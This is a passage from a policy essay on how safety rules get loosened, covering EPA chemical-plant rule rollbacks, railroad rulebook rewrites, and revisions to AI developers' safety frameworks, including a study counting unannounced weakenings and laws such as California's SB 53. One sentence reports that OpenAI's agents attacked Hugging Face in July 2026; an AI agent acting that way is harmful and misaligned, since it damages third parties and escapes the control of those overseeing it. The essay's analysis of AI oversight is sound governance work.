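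EPA published the 2017 amendments a week before Trump's first inauguration. The agency then tried to delay them, but in 2018 a federal appeals court struck down the delay, while confirming that EPA could still amend the rule. In December 2019, EPA rescinded most of the new accident prevention duties, calling them no longer "reasonable or practicable", as Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* records. Companies would not have had to comply with those duties until 2021 and 2022.

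In 2019 the EPA argued that places that already required studies of safer technology did not have lower accident rates than the rest of the country, using New Jersey as its main example. In 2022 the agency reexamined New Jersey and found that the relevant industries there had zero to two accidents a year, too few to support a conclusion.

A rough calculation supports the later view. Suppose New Jersey would have had ten accidents in ten years without its rule, and that accidents happen independently. Only a count of four or fewer would then be convincing at the usual 95% level. If the rule really halved the risk, so that one would expect five accidents, the chance of a count that low is

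e<sup>−5</sup> × (1 + 5 + 5<sup>2</sup>/2 + 5<sup>3</sup>/6 + 5<sup>4</sup>/24) ≈ 44%.

Even if a rule halved accidents, New Jersey's record therefore probably would not show it. This undermines EPA's 2019 conclusion but does not show that the studies work. For the 2024 rule, the agency relied instead on case studies, its own technical judgement, and the views of researchers and the federal board that investigates chemical accidents. EPA wanted companies to improve their processes before an accident, without waiting for the agency to take action against them individually.

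EPA acknowledges that its 2026 proposal returns to its 2019 argument. The agency says that many of the 2024 requirements duplicate the worker-safety regulator's and that people could misuse a map of hazardous sites. It estimates that the proposal would save $235 million to $240 million a year, about 70% of it from no longer requiring plants to adopt safer technology.

EPA also points to a fall in reportable accidents, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of facilities fell too, but the accident rate per facility dropped by about 40%. EPA takes this to suggest that many facilities already had successful programmes. The Environmental Protection Network replies in *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that the figures predate the core duties of the 2024 rule. It counts 335 accidents with effects beyond the site in the same period.

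Accidents fell without EPA's 2024 requirements, which weakens the claim that the requirements are urgent. EPA also objects that there is no sign in recent data of the requirements reducing accidents, but it is too early for any, because companies don't have to comply with the main requirements until May 2027, according to Mondaq. This is the second time EPA has written these requirements and then moved to withdraw them before there could be any evidence of their effect.

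The dispute has followed party lines. Oklahoma's attorney general called the 2024 changes "an egregious overreach", while the environmental law group Earthjustice accused the government of putting the chemical industry ahead of safety (Bennett-Steele, 2026, *Drummond praises EPA proposal to roll back Biden-era rule on industrial chemical*). In August 2026, the law firm Spencer Fane still described the rule as a proposal (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*).

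### Elections set the pace

Both rules were relaxed after a change of president, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a regulator slowly forgetting an accident. The quiet years after the accidents had mostly passed while the agencies were still writing the rules, which took six years for wells and almost four for chemical plants, so the accidents were no longer recent by the time companies faced the cost.

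The well control rule has held up much better. It took effect three months after publication, though some duties had later deadlines, so operators had begun to comply before the government changed its position. The main duties for chemical plants had deadlines four or five years away. Repealing a duty saves a company more if the company hasn't yet paid for the equipment, so a long lead time probably makes a rule easier to repeal. However, companies do need some time to comply, because plants have to train staff and research safer technology, as EPA said in 2024.

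### What publication exposed

Both agencies relaxed their published rules, but publication let outsiders see each change before it took effect. By contrast, the public learned of the Energy Department's rewritten reactor orders months after officials had approved them.

These revisions were all made publicly. EPA had to state both its earlier and its new reasons, give the savings from each provision, and publish the accident counts that its opponents then used against it. Anyone can compare the four versions of the chemical rule and see which duties were added and removed.

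Courts provide some protection against loosening. In a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court held that an agency must meet the same legal test to rescind a safety standard as to adopt one, so it cannot rescind one arbitrarily. But EPA cites more recent decisions under which an agency need not prove that its new policy is better than the old one. Judges check whether the agency has given good reasons, so a less safe rule can still pass if it is well explained.

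Publishing a rule also makes changes to its text easier to see than changes in how an agency applies it. The public learned about BSEE's 1,700 waivers from news reports. An agency that wanted to weaken a rule without an argument could leave the text unchanged and grant more waivers or send fewer inspectors.

### When loosening is right

Some rules written after accidents are overreactions. An inquiry studies one accident in depth and often recommends whatever would have prevented it, almost regardless of cost. But the next accident may have a different cause, and thousands of companies that had nothing to do with the first one must pay to comply. EPA makes this argument in its 2026 proposal, where it objects to imposing duties on whole industries because of individual incidents and opinions.

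Compliance also takes time that people could use for other safety work. Hale and colleagues cite an Australian study in which companies said their senior managers spent 25% of their time on compliance, though companies have a reason to exaggerate this figure. A rule can also create a hazard, as BSEE's concern about bringing blowout preventers to the surface too early suggests.

Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Regulators could hardly ever regulate rare disasters if they first had to show that a rule prevents them, but no rule would ever be repealed if critics had to show that it prevents nothing. The best grounds for relaxing a requirement are facts about the requirement itself, such as years of records in which a test never found a fault that another test had missed, which are much stronger grounds than a few years without an accident.

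EPA could have collected better evidence by introducing one of the new duties at a randomly chosen half of the country's covered facilities. At the 2023 accident rate, each half would have about 200 reportable accidents in five years. If the duty prevented 30% of them, one half would have about 140, and the gap of 60 would be roughly three times the variation normally expected from chance. The experiment would provide little evidence about the risk of another explosion like the one at West, but it would test whether the duty reduces accidents overall, a question that has now been argued over twice. The agency has asked the public how it could get better data on some of its requirements.

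### Rewriting rules without an accident

Organisations sometimes revise their rules without a disaster prompting them. Hale and colleagues mention two British government reviews, published in 2010 and 2011, that looked for regulations to repeal or simplify. The regulations proposed for repeal were mostly old and forgotten, so the repeals did little to reduce the burden.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *The Impact of Participatory Safety Rules Revision on Incident Rates, Liability Claims* (2007) explains how American railroads' rulebooks grew. When a worker was hurt doing something that no rule covered, managers often wrote a new rule. Mergers then combined hundreds of overlapping and sometimes conflicting rules. Compensation law also contributed to the growth, because an injured worker had to show that the employer was at fault, and some workers believed that managers wrote rules to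 limit the company's liability.

Several companies had teams of front-line workers rewrite the rules, with support from managers. The teams kept a rule only if workers could obey it 100% of the time and it described the only proper way to do the task. Anything else became a recommendation. The new books had far fewer rules, but the remaining ones were easier to enforce because workers could no longer say that a rule was impossible to follow or conflicted with another. Someone who compared only the length of the old and new books could mistake this for a relaxation of the rules.

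Researchers interviewed managers and workers at three railroads and a barge company, and examined injury data from three of the four companies. Interviewees reported better compliance and better relations between labour and management. Safety executives at two companies said that injury claims and the cost per claim had dropped significantly. These accounts are encouraging, but they come from people who had taken part in the revisions.

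The injury data were statistically inconclusive overall. One railroad, Kansas City Southern, had an improvement from 1999 that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. But before the rewriting started, its managers had begun to treat rule violations less punitively and had hired a consultant to build trust. The researchers could not tell whether the new rulebook or those earlier changes had caused the improvement.

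## How AI developers have revised their own safety frameworks

AI developers write their own safety rules, as the railroads did, and rewrite them far more often. They publish these rules as *safety frameworks*, which are policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and the ninth in July 2026. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

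In a typical safety framework, the developer describes a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and promises to test its models and take stated actions if a model crosses the threshold. No outsider has to accept the framework before it takes effect, whereas a regulator has to accept the safety cases that offshore operators write. The developer can also replace its framework. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy propose changes, and the company's board approves them. California and the European Union now attach some legal duties to these documents, but developers still decide most of what they promise.

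### What twelve frameworks commit developers to

By 2025 twelve developers had published frameworks, most of them after the 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised much more by adopting commitments other developers had already made.

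Many promises were missing or too vague to check. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. Such phrases give an outsider as little to check as the rule "hazards shall be identified" gives an auditor. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The percentages depend on the scoring criteria, which follow an earlier proposal for managing AI risk that three of the six scorers helped write. They checked only whether a framework contained a commitment, so the percentages don't measure how good the commitments were or whether developers kept them. The scorers also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

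Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. One example is Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research. Until September 2025, the definition gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of what would count. The next version referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but this one no longer gave outsiders a figure to compare with the measured rate of progress.

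### How to count a silent revision

A few examples cannot show how common such changes are. Zhu (2026) tries to count them in *Silent Revision*, a preprint from the Oxford Internet Institute. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks that could still be found, along with any explanations the developers had published for their revisions. Zhu then traced 710 instances of commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had issued more than one.

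A commitment here is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may". For each one, Zhu recorded whether the later version kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu also listed new commitments. A change was *material* if it altered the commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Rewording and renumbering did not count as material.

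A second test then classified each material change by how much a reader could learn about it from the developer's own account of the revision alone. A change is announced if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. Microsoft, for example, used to commit to discussing improvements to its framework every six months and now commits to doing so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader learns that the timing changed but not that the discussions may become less frequent. A change is silent if the account doesn't identify it even this loosely.

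Zhu combines these counts into two rates:

strict silent revision rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient silent revision rate = silent / all material changes

Suppose a developer makes 20 material changes, announces 7, partly announces 7 and doesn't mention 6. The strict rate of unannounced changes counts the partly announced ones and is 13/20, or 65%. The lenient rate leaves them out and is 6/20, or 30%. The difference is the share of changes that a reader could find in the text by following a hint in the announcement.

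### What the count found

The real figures are almost the same as in this example. Eight of the twelve revisions came with some written account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The strict rate is therefore 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%), and the lenient rate is 30% (26% to 35%).

| Revision | Material changes | Share of altered commitments that became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
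|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 82% | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 93% | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 94% | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 74% | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 38% | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 46% | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 69% | 86% | 62% |
| Naver (South Korea), July 2026 | 24 | 73% | 71% | 25% |
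| xAI, four revisions, 2025–2026 | 88 | 65% | No account | No account |

xAI, which makes the Grok models, published no explanation of any of its four revisions, so Zhu left them out of both rates. Treating all 88 of its changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%. The rates also leave out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a *redline*, a marked-up copy that shows every alteration. The 64% therefore describes what happens when a developer explains its revision only in words.

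Longer accounts did not make disclosure much more complete. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision ran to about 14,000 words by Zhu's count, but two-thirds of the changes were silent or only partly announced. The strict rate tended to be lower where the developer listed more separate changes, though eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern. Zhu also tested a redline by tracing one small Anthropic revision. The redline marked all five material changes, but the written summaries that came with it left two unannounced.

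A developer can also change a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same label. Most of the changes were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a text, also labeled version 1.1, that defined more narrowly which models it covered.

Across all twelve revisions, developers altered 306 existing commitments, and 75% of these alterations weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Zhu counted commitments that were both strengthened and weakened as weakened, but leaving them out only lowers the share to 70%. The 75% figure also excludes 173 new commitments. With these included, just under half of all material changes were weakenings or removals. These counts don't show whether the loosened commitments matter more than the new ones.

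Weakenings were harder to notice than strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. If either direction were equally likely in each revision, weakenings would be more often silent in at least seven of the eight about 3.5% of the time. However, some of these comparisons rest on very few cases. For example, OpenAI's revision had only two strengthenings.

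On the lenient measure, the difference almost disappears, with developers leaving 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings completely unannounced. But they partly announced 37% of weakenings and only 22% of strengthenings, so a reader was more likely to learn that a topic had changed without learning that the commitment had become weaker.

Zhu considers two explanations. The first, based on Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy, is that people who write a changelog record the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments. This would explain gaps, but not why weakenings would be harder to spot. The second is that organisations describe what they add more readily than what they loosen. The strict figures fit the second explanation better, but Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the changelog writers may just be proud of the new parts.

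### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu held the hypothesis, wrote the definitions and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did the repeat rounds that tested its consistency. Anthropic makes Claude, and its framework supplied more than two-fifths of the changes behind the 64%. The framework's two revisions came out near the average, so there is no obvious favouritism, but coding by people with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

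The coders agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but less on whether the developer had announced the change. Two further Claude models recoded a sample and matched Zhu on 76% of the cases that had to be classified as announced, partly announced or silent. Their agreement on a standard measure that corrects for chance was below the level usually required for even tentative conclusions. Almost all the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

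The checks also lowered the strict rate from 67% to 64% and the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate fell further mainly because Zhu decided that many changes first counted as silent had been partially mentioned. The claim that most changes are hard to identify from the developer's account is therefore better supported than any claim about how many go completely unmentioned.

The rate also depends on the unit of counting, because a developer that splits one promise into three can turn one unannounced change into three. Zhu therefore recounted by section of the document, counting all the changes in a section as announced if the developer had announced any of them. The strict rate is 49% on this generous basis. Nobody has made the same count for aviation rules or building codes, so it is unclear whether AI developers are unusual.

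### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's weakening of its safety framework is the best-known case, and the company announced it at length. Its first policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter levels for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The rule was brief, had a definite consequence, and applied whatever other developers did.

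Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause in two stages. In October 2024, it replaced the general commitment with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" when it could not implement the required safeguards immediately. Two executives could now approve simpler interim measures, as long as these gave the same level of assurance. Zhu codes this change as silent, having found no mention of it in the company's account. In the changelog, which Anthropic still reprints, the company described itself as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Although Anthropic could reasonably argue that an equally good interim measure is an adequate safeguard, the new text let it continue where the original required it to stop until it complied.

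Until 2026, Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to pause training. If it was training a model at least as capable as one that needed its stricter security standard, it would stop until it had met that standard. Version 3.0 of its framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment and another to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in certain circumstances.

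The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The more demanding safeguards are now mostly recommendations. Anthropic still commits to delay its work in some situations, which depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Delay as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
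| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction in risk, and delay as needed until it does. |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying. |

"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Neither commitment to delay applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic writes that a pause by one developer while others continue "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". The company has not committed to pausing in that situation, though it says it would strongly consider doing so.

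### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the revision. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but the unclear results did little to persuade them.

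Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which considered a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competition and growth. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

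Its central argument is that a pause by the most careful developer could leave the world less safe. If others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Some of this is persuasive, and Anthropic was right to say openly that it did not expect to comply. But a waiver, like those NASA granted for Shuttle components, would at least have left the original rule in place. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and recorded each decision to depart from it, including who made the decision and why. The new policy does some of this by keeping the stricter safeguards as recommendations and committing Anthropic to discuss in its reports whether it meets them.

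Version 3.0 also added a duty to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals on which Anthropic will grade itself. Every three to six months, Anthropic must now also publish a Risk Report that explains what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by comparing its risks with those of competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. An outside expert must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk.

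### The case against the new commitment

Anthropic's old pause requirement depended on how capable its own model was and whether certain safeguards existed. The new duty to delay depends instead on what the company believes about its rivals. Rivals keep their progress secret, so "clear evidence" that none of them is close will be rare. Even with such evidence, the duty ends when the company stops believing it has a significant lead. An outside auditor would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken this commitment.

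Before version 3.0, Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. If every developer may relax its safeguards when another does, each release with poor safeguards becomes a precedent for the next, without any developer breaking a promise. Vaughan described accepted limits shifting in the same way inside NASA.

The timing also invites suspicion. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company then replaced the thresholds and their safeguards just as the old ones might have begun to apply. Anthropic says it wanted to be open about the problem before reaching the higher levels, which is better than breaking a promise afterwards. Still, a commitment does little to restrain a developer that withdraws it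 whenever it is about to become difficult to keep.

Critics can also cite Anthropic's own assessment. The company credits the original policy with compelling it to develop filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, which a stricter set of safeguards required. The possibility of having to hold back a model presumably added to the pressure. Anthropic hopes the public goals in the Roadmap will create similar pressure, but it can miss one without having to delay a model.

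Version 3.0 also continues a move away from detail that began in 2024, when Anthropic described its new safeguard requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". The company now says a specific list of controls for future models is "overly rigid" and that a developer should instead make a strong argument for safety. Offshore safety cases follow the same reasoning, but at Anthropic the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy usually make the final decision, rather than a regulator.

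### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic has kept revising the policy since February 2026, and has published a redline each time.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automating AI research. Stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. |
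| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports. |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again. Required Anthropic to disclose when it leaves something out of a public report. Guaranteed the full reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance. |

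These versions strengthen the framework in some places and weaken it in others. The change in 3.2 gives a body other than management some power over who checks the company's work. The change in 3.4 could leave fewer employees able to spot a problem in a full report, though Anthropic has a fair reason, since the reports may contain very sensitive information. Anthropic described the changes in 3.1 as mostly clarifications, while Zhu counted four weakened commitments and one new one.

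The research threshold matters most, because the commitments to delay and the duty to seek outside review depend on it. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, or the company expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In July the company added that the threshold would not be met if progress were steady or slowing, even if it were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. It reasoned that progress in that case might only be continuing at the same rate. Some readers of the earlier text would have thought this case met the threshold.

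METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned how Anthropic had applied its threshold after examining the company's August report with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

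Five days later, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had determined the threshold was met (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. On 9 November it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

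Both statements can be true, but together they make it unclear what the policy requires. An expectation is enough to meet the threshold, while the duty to seek outside review applies to a model that has crossed it. If no existing model has crossed it, Anthropic could argue that the duty has not yet begun. The promise to delay covers models that the company "will imminently develop", so it might already apply, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Under the original policy, the next question would have been whether the safeguards were ready.

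Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report, says the determination obliges Anthropic to consider further measures, including wider monitoring of its models' activities and stronger security. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Anthropic's current policy requires it to hold a model back in fewer situations than before, though it remains free to do so in others.

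### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI tied its safeguards to its rivals' conduct ten months before Anthropic did. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, applies safeguards to models that reach a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. One clause lets OpenAI adjust these safeguards if another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI listed this change among the twelve items in its changelog, so Zhu counts it as an announced weakening. In September 2025, Google DeepMind also allowed for comparisons with competitors in its decisions about whether to deploy a model.

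The argument for such clauses is that someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so once a dangerous model is freely available, strict safeguards on a second one prevent less harm. This reasoning applies better to misuse than to loss of control, because one company losing control of its model does not make it any safer for another company to lose control of its own.

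The changelog's twelve items include the clause on rivals but omit at least two other changes. In the earlier version, OpenAI committed to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, while Version 2 leaves third-party evaluation to the company's discretion. Under a new footnote, smaller or modified versions of a model below the High level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

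OpenAI began revising its safety rules again after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. When Zhu fixed the rules for coding the frameworks on 3 September, the newest OpenAI Preparedness Framework in the collection was a copy of version 2 with minor typographical corrections. The attack therefore happened under a framework that had been essentially unchanged for more than a year, so a framework's stability is not evidence that a developer's controls are adequate.

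The right remedy depends on whether the framework had a gap or staff did not follow it. Readers would need a list of the changed commitments to tell whether OpenAI's revision is a response to the attack, because a company could make a general promise to strengthen safety while loosening other commitments.

### Weaker text and weaker practice

A developer can increase or reduce its safety work whether or not it weakens its framework. Neither Zhu nor Stelling and colleagues measured what the companies did. Most of the public evidence on practice comes from Anthropic, and much of it is the company's description of itself.

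The earliest evidence comes from Anthropic's 2024 review of its compliance with the first policy, which Anthropic (2026) reproduces in a list of policy updates. The company finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required between a tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

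Anthropic could report a three-day delay because it had set a deadline. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, saying that frequent testing had led to rushed work, and dropped the fixed margin, saying that nobody could estimate it reliably. Both reasons are plausible, but the revision also meant that the same conduct would no longer count as a lapse. Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

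There is also evidence that safety work has continued or increased since the pause commitment disappeared. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing the method with the outsiders on its defences against biological weapons. It had been only moderately confident of success, so the goal was not trivial. Another early goal, however, only required Anthropic to launch some ambitious security projects, which is much easier than making them work.

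METR's review is better evidence, because METR reached its own conclusions and disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. Anthropic went further than its written policy required by inviting METR. The policy did not automatically require an outside review, because the company had not classed any model in the August report as highly capable.

The review was limited because Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the decision by saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR also found that Anthropic was developing its systems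 about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the same amount of safety work would have had to cover more new capabilities each month.

This evidence shows that much of Anthropic's safety work is voluntary, but not that the work has eroded since version 3.0. The company could stop inviting METR without breaking any commitment, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust had asked for a review or a heavily redacted report covered a model that Anthropic itself had judged to be over the threshold.

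## Rules that make a standard hard to weaken

Anthropic could remove its promise to pause because it controlled the document containing it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now given such documents some legal force, and nuclear, labour and energy law contain stronger protections against relaxing a standard. Each protects against some kinds of weakening but not others. For example, a duty to explain changes does not help when people stop following a rule that hasn't changed, and an auditor who checks a company against its current rules will not notice that last year's were stricter.

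### What California's SB 53 fixes

SB 53 made California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its main duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has required each of these companies to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, but the company decides most of what it promises on each.

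| Topic | What SB 53 requires | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | A description of how the company sets and assesses its thresholds | Where the thresholds lie and which tests to run |
| Safeguards | A description of how it responds to the results | Which safeguards to use, and whether to hold back a model |
| Outside assessors | A description of how it uses them, and a summary of their role when it releases a model | How much access they get and, on a literal reading, whether to hire any |
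| Models used inside the company | A summary of any risk assessment, sent to the state every three months | Another "reasonable schedule", if it prefers one |
| Revision | A yearly review, and a published justification for any material change | Whether the change makes the framework stronger or weaker |

Before California's SB 53, developers' frameworks were voluntary, and a developer that broke its own risked little more than embarrassment. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek them, but this gives someone outside the company some power to enforce the framework.

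The penalty also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises. Suppose one developer promises to test its models every month and another promises to test them "periodically". If both skip testing for three months, the first could owe up to $3 million and the second would probably owe nothing.

SB 53 lets a developer weaken its own safety commitments as long as it publishes the new text and a justification. For example, a developer may replace "we will pause" with "we will consider pausing." The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

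A company can also choose which document it uses to meet its legal duty. Zhu found that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose wording on revisions follows SB 53 almost exactly. If Anthropic relies on that document to satisfy the law, the penalty for breaking its framework may not apply to a promise that appears only in its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance document has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts it, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

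The bill became weaker on its way through the legislature. One California Assembly analysis describes a version that would have required audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The enacted law does not require these audits. Another Assembly analysis lists later amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

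### An explanation or a list

A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification for the change, so the change can take effect before outsiders read it. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification", so the developer makes the first judgement about whether it must publish and justify a change.

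The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a detailed way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show compliance another way. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months and attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed. They must send the update within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

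The AI Office receives every version, so a company cannot count on the old text disappearing. The public sees less, because the Code asks signatories to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to deal with the risks. Since August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short a time to show how firmly the Commission will use these powers.

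Zhu argues that both sets of rules require the wrong thing. A justification explains why a framework changed, but it may not identify which commitments changed. "We made our testing requirements more flexible" could describe extending one deadline or removing six tests. Removals were among the hardest changes to identify in Zhu's count, with 23 of 31 classed as silent on the strict measure.

Zhu therefore proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. For example, a company might write that it used to test every three months, now tests every six, and regards this as a weakening. A full redline would meet this requirement automatically.

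A reasonable objection is that a redline marks every edit without showing which ones matter. Zhu accepts that companies could comply in form only, by publishing a heavily marked document and leaving readers to find the important changes. Requiring both the list and the redline would help, since readers could check one against the other, but the company would still decide what counts as material.

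A more serious problem is that the duty creates more work for careful developers. A developer with 70 precise commitments might need an entry for any of them, while one with ten vague commitments can change its practice without revising its framework. Unless the law also sets a minimum for what a framework must contain, the duty could encourage companies to write frameworks that never need revising.

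The existing disclosure duties have not clearly helped. Zhu compared revisions before and after SB 53 took effect and found that the strict silent revision rate was 60% before and 67% after. With only three revisions in the first group and five in the second, the comparison cannot show whether the law improved or worsened disclosure. Requiring a list of changes would also not stop a company from weakening its standard. Anthropic, for example, dropped its commitment to pause and explained the change at length.

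### Permission to promise less

US nuclear operators have long had to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before weakening their quality assurance programmes. Each programme is a written account of the inspections, audits and records an operator uses to check its own work. Under the NRC's licensing rules, an operator may revise this document on its own as long as it does not reduce its commitments. A request to reduce them must identify the change, give the reason and explain why the reduced programme would still meet the regulations.

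This is very close to what Zhu wants, but it adds a power to refuse. It is also a good precedent for AI, because a quality assurance programme, like a safety framework, is written by the company and describes checks that the company could quietly stop doing. Under such a rule, an AI developer could add tests freely but would need permission to drop one.

The rule can still fail. A change counts as accepted if the NRC does not reply within 60 days, so an understaffed regulator may approve cuts by default. The operator also makes the first decision about whether a change reduces its commitments, and may get it wrong.

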